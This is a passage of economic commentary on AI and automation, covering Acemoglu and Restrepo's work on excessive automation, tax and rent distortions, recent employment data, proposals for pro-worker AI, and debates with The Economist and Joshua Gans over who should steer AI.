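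Their criticism of the second row is stronger. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, the share rises to about 50 percent. Changing only this number would lift Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.5 percent.

Aghion and Bunel's full range is 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. They also compare AI with earlier technologies, which gives 0.8 points a year if AI resembles the digital boom of the late 1990s and 1.3 if it resembles electrification in the 1920s. None of these figures includes AI's effect on research, which could matter more than everything in the table.

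Acemoglu had not raised the forecast by July 2026. In the essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (Chinese translation in Huxiu, 2026), he restates his estimate of two years earlier that AI will replace no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He estimates that by the end of the decade AI could automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20 percent of US work, and that firms would actually automate about a quarter of these. These figures are close to those in the first two rows of the table.

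Acemoglu concedes that AI models have since improved much faster than expected, but he still sees few applications that change how firms produce things. One example is speech recognition. In 1997 the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was about 95 percent accurate, yet consumers gained little from further advances over the next two decades, partly because its owners went bankrupt or turned to other markets. Even with a 1 percent error rate, users had to check every message.

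This argument for slow adoption remains reasonable even as models improve, but it supports only the assumption that firms will automate a quarter of the work AI can do. The 20 percent figure was a judgment about how much work AI would be able to do, and by Acemoglu's own account it was too cautious. If AI can do 40 percent of the work and firms still automate only a quarter of that, they will automate 10 percent of the total rather than 5.

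### Jobs and productivity so far

The data from 2025 and 2026 do not show a collapse in employment. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The layoff count depends on the reasons companies choose to give, and it misses any hiring that companies avoided because of AI.

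That omission may matter, since the clearest early effects are on hiring. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that US companies adopting AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13 percent. In online freelance markets, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent. In Denmark, the effects were smaller than 1 percent.

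The same review finds productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, but these gains are not yet clear in national figures. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent so far, or 0.6 percent with the stock market boom included. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The construction boom is spending on AI rather than a saving from its use, so it should not count as the chapter's productivity effect.

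Call centers are a useful test because the 2019 paper named automated customer service as an example of a so-so technology. Worldwide call center employment grew for more than a decade, peaked in December 2023 and has since fallen 5.3 percent, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This resembles the chapter's account of low-skill workers crowding into the tasks that remain.

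The Philippines fits this pattern less easily, because its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). These firms do more than answer calls, and some of the growth could be work that moved there from richer countries.

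The employment figures are consistent with displacement, but they cannot show whether the automation is so-so, which depends on how much a chatbot saves. The best-known productivity figure comes from a US company where an AI assistant made customer service agents 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent after three months, but it does not settle the question because the agents were still doing the job. Judging the 2019 example would require the full cost of resolving a complaint with and without a person, including the customer's time, since a chatbot that passes half its callers to an agent may save very little.

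### When machines can do all essential work

All of this evidence comes from economies where production still requires human work. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens under artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute".

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production is plausibly bottleneck work, and live theater is plausibly supplementary. As compute expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but only because using compute for it is not worthwhile.

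In the long run, output then depends on compute and labor in a simple way. A stripped-down version is

Y = a × (Q + c × L)

where Q is the amount of compute, L the number of workers, c the compute needed to do one worker's job, and a the output from each unit of compute. The wage is a × c, which is what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The labor share is cL / (Q + cL). If there is as much compute as it would take to replace every worker, the labor share is one-half. If there is 99 times as much, the share is 1 percent. The wage is the same in both cases.

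Wages don't have to fall to zero, and work that takes a lot of compute to reproduce could pay well. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of income approaches zero. The title means that output would hardly change if people stopped working.

Capital accumulation protects the average wage in Caselli and Manning's result but not in Restrepo's, because compute can stand in for labor and labor is no longer scarce. New tasks do not help either if machines can also do them. People do not keep two-thirds of income, as they do in Aghion, Jones and Jones's example, because that example requires people to keep doing some essential tasks. Restrepo's result depends just as heavily on compute continuing to grow. If energy or materials capped compute, the labor share would stop falling before it reached zero.

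## Excessive automation and the choice of AI's direction

US productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2015. Over ten years, output per hour grows by about 32 percent at the earlier rate and about 14 percent at the later one. Smartphones, cloud computing and cheaper robots arrived during the second period, so economists who expected new technology to speed up growth had to explain the slowdown.

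Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that excessive automation may partly explain why productivity growth has been slow. Unlike so-so automation, which still saves a little, excessive automation is profitable for the firm but costs society more than it saves. This can happen only if the prices a firm pays differ from what labor and machines cost the economy, and the chapter gives two reasons why they might.

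### When the wrong machine pays

The first reason for excessive automation is tax. Suppose a worker can do a job for 100 and a machine can do it for 105. The worker is cheaper, but a 10 percent tax subsidy brings the machine's price down to 94.5. The firm installs the machine and saves 5.5. The subsidy costs taxpayers 10.5, so society loses 5 overall.

The second is worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn or produce elsewhere. Rents can arise when a union bargains for higher pay, or when an employer pays extra to keep people from leaving. Suppose a worker earns 120 but would produce and earn 100 in another job, and a machine that does the same work costs 110. The firm saves 10 by automating, but the worker loses 20 by changing jobs, so society loses 10 overall.

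Neither distortion makes all automation excessive. With the subsidy, only machines that cost between 100 and about 111 reduce total output, and with the rent, only those that cost between 100 and 120 do. A machine that costs 60 raises total output in both cases, although the worker who earned the rent still loses 20.

Automation lowers total income in these examples, so the winners gain too little to compensate the losers. Economists' usual answer to worries about automation, that such compensation is possible, depends on total income rising. In the second case, even if the firm handed over its entire gain of 10, the worker would still be 10 worse off. Redistribution could share the loss more fairly, but it could not leave everyone better off than if the firm had kept the worker.

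Waste of this kind is probably much too small to explain the productivity slowdown. In the chapter's model, using machines that cost 10 percent too much in 1 percent of tasks lowers output by about 0.1 percent. To take 1.5 percentage points off annual growth, firms would have to make that mistake in about 15 percent of tasks every year. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later estimate of displacement after 1987 corresponds to less than half a percent of tasks a year. Even if the true figure is several times higher, direct waste explains only a small part of the slowdown.

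### Research drawn away from new tasks

The chapter's third mechanism could do more damage. Inventors develop what firms will pay for, so the same distortions can shift research from new tasks to automation. Suppose a research team can develop either the machine from the rent example, which is worth 10 per job to firms, or a new task for people that is worth 8 to both firms and society. The team chooses the machine, so society loses 10 instead of gaining 8.

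New tasks raise productivity as well as the labor share, so growth slows when fewer of them appear. The loss can build up over time, because later inventions draw on earlier ones. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, automation makes labor cheaper, which encourages inventors to create new tasks again. Subsidies for machines weaken that correction, as do rents that keep wages high after workers have lost tasks.

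This is a more plausible route to a large slowdown, but it is hard to test because nobody can count the tasks that engineers did not invent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo add only that the decisions of firms, workers and others shape the creation of new tasks, and they leave the effect of policy on AI's path for later study. The NBER does not allow policy recommendations in its volumes, which may partly explain their restraint. They were much less reserved in their later work.

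### From a possibility to a diagnosis

The change began a year later, when Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* that recent technology had leaned too far toward automation and that AI was heading the same way. An industrial robot does a narrow set of jobs, but they described AI as a "technology platform" that developers can take in many directions, including toward new tasks for people.

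Acemoglu and Restrepo's main example is teaching. Software could track how each pupil responds to different ways of presenting a subject and recommend what to try next. Schools would then need more teachers, with more varied skills, to give individual instruction. In health care, AI could let nurses and technicians diagnose and treat more conditions. In factories, augmented reality could help people do high-precision work alongside machines.

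The teaching example relies on the idea that pupils have different "learning styles", for which psychologists have found little support. Acemoglu's 2026 essay, as translated in Huxiu, gives a version that does not rely on this idea, in which a tool predicts where students will have difficulty so that the teacher can step in.

To explain why the market wouldn't produce such tools anyway, Acemoglu and Restrepo repeat the points about taxes and rents and add four others. Inventors do not collect all the benefits of their work. Researchers and companies tend to follow whichever approach is ahead, even if another could be more productive. The US government has become more timid about steering research. Silicon Valley, in their view, admires the removal of fallible humans for its own sake.

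Some of these points do not by themselves show a bias toward automation. Automation also has benefits that its inventors cannot collect, so the first point favors new tasks only if their uncollected benefits are larger. Researchers could also get stuck on an approach that is good for workers. The case for a bias toward automation therefore depends on the taxes, the rents and the social value of employment, which firms ignore.

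The paper also describes two obstacles that do not come from a bias toward machines, so equal taxes on labor and capital would not remove them. Schools would need money to hire the extra teachers, and doctors and hospitals might resist giving nurses more to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that they have no "definitive evidence" that research money is going to the wrong kind of AI, only good reasons not to trust the market to find the right balance.

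### Measuring the two distortions

The tax argument is easier to check. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) measure how differently the United States taxes labor and capital. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their research brief, labor has faced an average tax rate of about 25 percent in recent decades, while the rate on capital such as equipment, software and buildings fell to 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. As a rough illustration, if tax adds 25 percent to the cost of a worker and 5 percent to the cost of a machine, a firm will prefer a machine that costs up to 19 percent more than the worker before tax.

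A gap between the rates does not prove that the tax system is wrong. Many economists favor low taxes on capital because investment responds strongly to them, and in the chapter's model more capital raises wages. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore calculate the best tax rates, given how much the supply of capital and labor responds to taxes and how badly the labor market works. They find that moving to those rates would raise employment by about 4 percent and the labor share by a little under one percentage point. The gain in jobs is substantial, but the change would not reverse the fall in the labor share.

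In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo study worker rents, the pay workers receive above what they could earn elsewhere. A firm saves most by replacing the workers with the highest rents, so automation tends to go first to their jobs. Using US data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers, and that lost rents account for about a fifth of that. They also estimate that the loss of these high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation.

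This is their strongest evidence on the social cost of automation. But an offset of 60 to 90 percent still leaves a gain, so automation as a whole did not make the economy poorer, even if some of it did. The estimate also depends on distinguishing rents from pay for unpleasant work or for skills missing from the data. If some of the measured rent is really such pay, the true loss is smaller.

### Power, and a program for pro-worker AI

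In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more broadly that technology has no "preordained direction", a statement Gans considers the most important part of their argument in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the shared prosperity of the postwar decades to the combination of new tasks and strong unions, and say it ended when politics turned against unions and fewer new jobs appeared.

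The chapter traces excessive automation to prices that economists can at least try to measure, while the book gives much more weight to who has the power to choose a technology and what they want from it. The book's explanation may be closer to how companies make decisions, but it is harder to test. In his 2026 essay, Acemoglu gives four reasons for the AI industry's attachment to automation, none of which is a tax or a rent: large companies' existing business of selling software and advertising, a concentrated market that keeps out newcomers, a fixation on superhuman machines, and technology leaders' low opinion of human skill.

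In November 2023, Acemoglu told a US Senate committee that AI could take a "pro-human" direction, which would be good for workers and citizens and do far more for shared prosperity (Acemoglu 2023). He also set out a program for "pro-worker AI" with Johnson and David Autor. A 2026 paper by the three, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable".

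A Project Syndicate commentary, reprinted in the Dhaka Courier, lists the proposals. The 2023 program called for:

- equal tax treatment of labor and of equipment or algorithms
- limits on intrusive surveillance at work, and a stronger voice for workers
- public money for technologies that complement people
- more AI expertise in government
- efforts to steer how schools and health care adopt AI

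The 2026 program added antitrust enforcement and intellectual-property protection for workers' expertise. Acemoglu's essay from that year also proposes a tax on digital advertising and a market where experts could sell high-quality data.

### Can anyone tell which AI will create tasks?

A government that wants to support AI that creates new tasks for workers has to be able to identify it, which looks difficult given the mixed effects of cash machines and the internet on jobs. The Conversable Economist blogger recalls that the internet made him better at his job because he could look up articles from his desk, so he checked many more of them.

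The best reply comes from patent research by Autor and colleagues, which found that the wording of patents helped predict which inventions would lead to new work. Inventors write patents before anyone knows how their inventions will affect employment, so a technology's direction is partly visible early on.

But that is an average over many patents and several decades, so it would not help an official much in choosing among ten grant applications. AI models are even harder to classify, since the same model can help a teacher plan lessons or run a course with no teacher. Governments would have to judge particular products, and they would often be wrong.

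How much this objection matters depends on the policy. Equal taxation requires no forecast about any technology. A grant for a trial in a few schools requires some foresight, but a failed trial loses little money. The objection is strongest against attempts to decide in advance how whole industries should use AI.

### Taxing automation or compensating workers

Another common objection is that governments should let firms automate and then help the people who lose out, because a tax on automation also stops firms from adopting worthwhile machines.

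A tax on the machine can work in the rent example. If the tax is 20, equal to the worker's rent, the firm won't install a machine that costs 110, because it would pay 130 to replace a worker who costs 120. It will still install a machine that costs 95, for a total of 115. But in an industry without rents, where workers earn 100 and produce 100, the same tax would keep out a machine that costs 85, even though that machine would save society 15. To set the tax correctly, the government needs to know the rent in each kind of job. No tax authority has that information, and employers and unions would have reason to mislead it.

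Beraja and Zorzi give another reason to act, one that does not depend on rents. Displaced workers need time to find other work, and many cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms do not take this into account when they decide how fast to automate. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, a government that cannot tide these workers over would slow automation to improve efficiency, even if it did not care about inequality. Earlier arguments for taxing automation assumed that workers either move between jobs easily or do not move at all.

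Their result supports slowing automation rather than permanently reducing it. The result weakens as unemployment insurance and retraining improve, so it is partly an argument for compensation. Where rents or subsidies have made automation wasteful, compensation is not enough because it doesn't recover the wasted resources. It would be sensible to remove the tax advantage first, then insure displaced workers, and reserve special taxes on automation for cases with good evidence of rents.

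### The Economist's attack

In August 2026 The Economist published an article headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Much of it was about Acemoglu's research on why some countries are rich, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel prize, and especially about the poor data on colonial settlers' deaths in a famous 2001 paper. That criticism, right or wrong, is irrelevant to whether firms automate too much.

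According to passages quoted by Mindel (2026) in *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*, the article also criticized Acemoglu's views on technology, saying that *Power and Progress* treats a thousand years of innovation mainly as a story of elite capture and plays down how much richer technology has made the average person. An unnamed economist quoted in Noahpinion said that Acemoglu uses his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed".

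Acemoglu told reporters that the article felt like a "hit piece", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. The Economist then printed a letter from him. He wrote that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, its critique was the unconvincing one, according to Yıldız (2026) in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*. The Project Syndicate commentary accused The Economist of attacking his reputation to weaken his influence on AI policy.

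The dispute about motives doesn't help decide who is right. The long-run gains do not show that today's mix of technologies is the best available, even if a history can dwell too much on episodes such as the slow growth of British wages in the Industrial Revolution. The remark about failed policies is too general to assess without knowing which policies the economist meant.

Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu from the left but makes a more useful complaint, calling his proposals "all too vague". That criticism is fair for "workers' voice" and for steering whole sectors, but less fair for equal tax rates.

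Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, sees an inconsistency in Acemoglu's views. The recent research linking a shortage of young workers to higher productivity is partly Acemoglu's own, yet in *Harms of AI* (2021) he warned that AI on its current path could push wages down without making workers more productive. Smith asks how Acemoglu can tell people that automation means they shouldn't worry about aging, and also tell them to worry a lot about automation.

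Automation saves firms more when workers are scarce, so Acemoglu cannot treat it as excessive in general. He has to show that the wage in a particular job is well above what the worker could produce elsewhere, or that taxes led the firm to automate when it otherwise would not have.

### Who should decide

Mindel asks what happens when the public that is supposed to steer technology disagrees about its direction. Acemoglu raised a related question in a series he posted about AI on Twitter in October 2026. Joshua Gans, an editor of the volume that contains the chapter, replied to each question and collected the exchange in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026).

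Acemoglu argues that a technology that will change every part of life cannot be left to experts. If AI is even half as important as its developers claim, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He expects four objections: that politics is too polarized, that most citizens do not understand AI well enough, that competition between companies and between countries provides enough discipline, and that the industry's leaders are trustworthy. He replies to the first that polarization can be overcome and that big decisions sometimes bring societies together.

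Gans accepts part of Acemoglu's diagnosis. He agrees that people always choose the goals an AI system learns to pursue, so the staff of a few laboratories are imposing their preferences on everyone else, often without anyone noticing. But he disagrees with Acemoglu's proposal to keep AI within safe domains, much as laboratories contain pathogens. Gans objects that this would hold back discovery and leave experimentation to a few people. He thinks most people would never have used AI under such rules. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with human failings. He discloses an interest, since his own startup would probably not survive strict rules.

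That exchange was about AI systems that misbehave, not about jobs, but the point about experimentation is also a problem for Acemoglu's economics. People found most of the new work of the past century by trying things, not by planning it, and rules that confined AI to approved uses could block new tasks along with excessive automation. Waiting for harm before acting is also risky, because workers who lose a well-paid job may not get another like it, and a later change of policy would not make up for the years they had lost.

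Democracies can influence the direction of AI through taxes and research funding, without approving uses one at a time. Legislatures already set the taxes on wages and equipment and decide how much public money goes to research and what it is for. Voters who disagree about which AI products should exist could still agree that the tax system should not pay firms to choose a machine over a cheaper worker.
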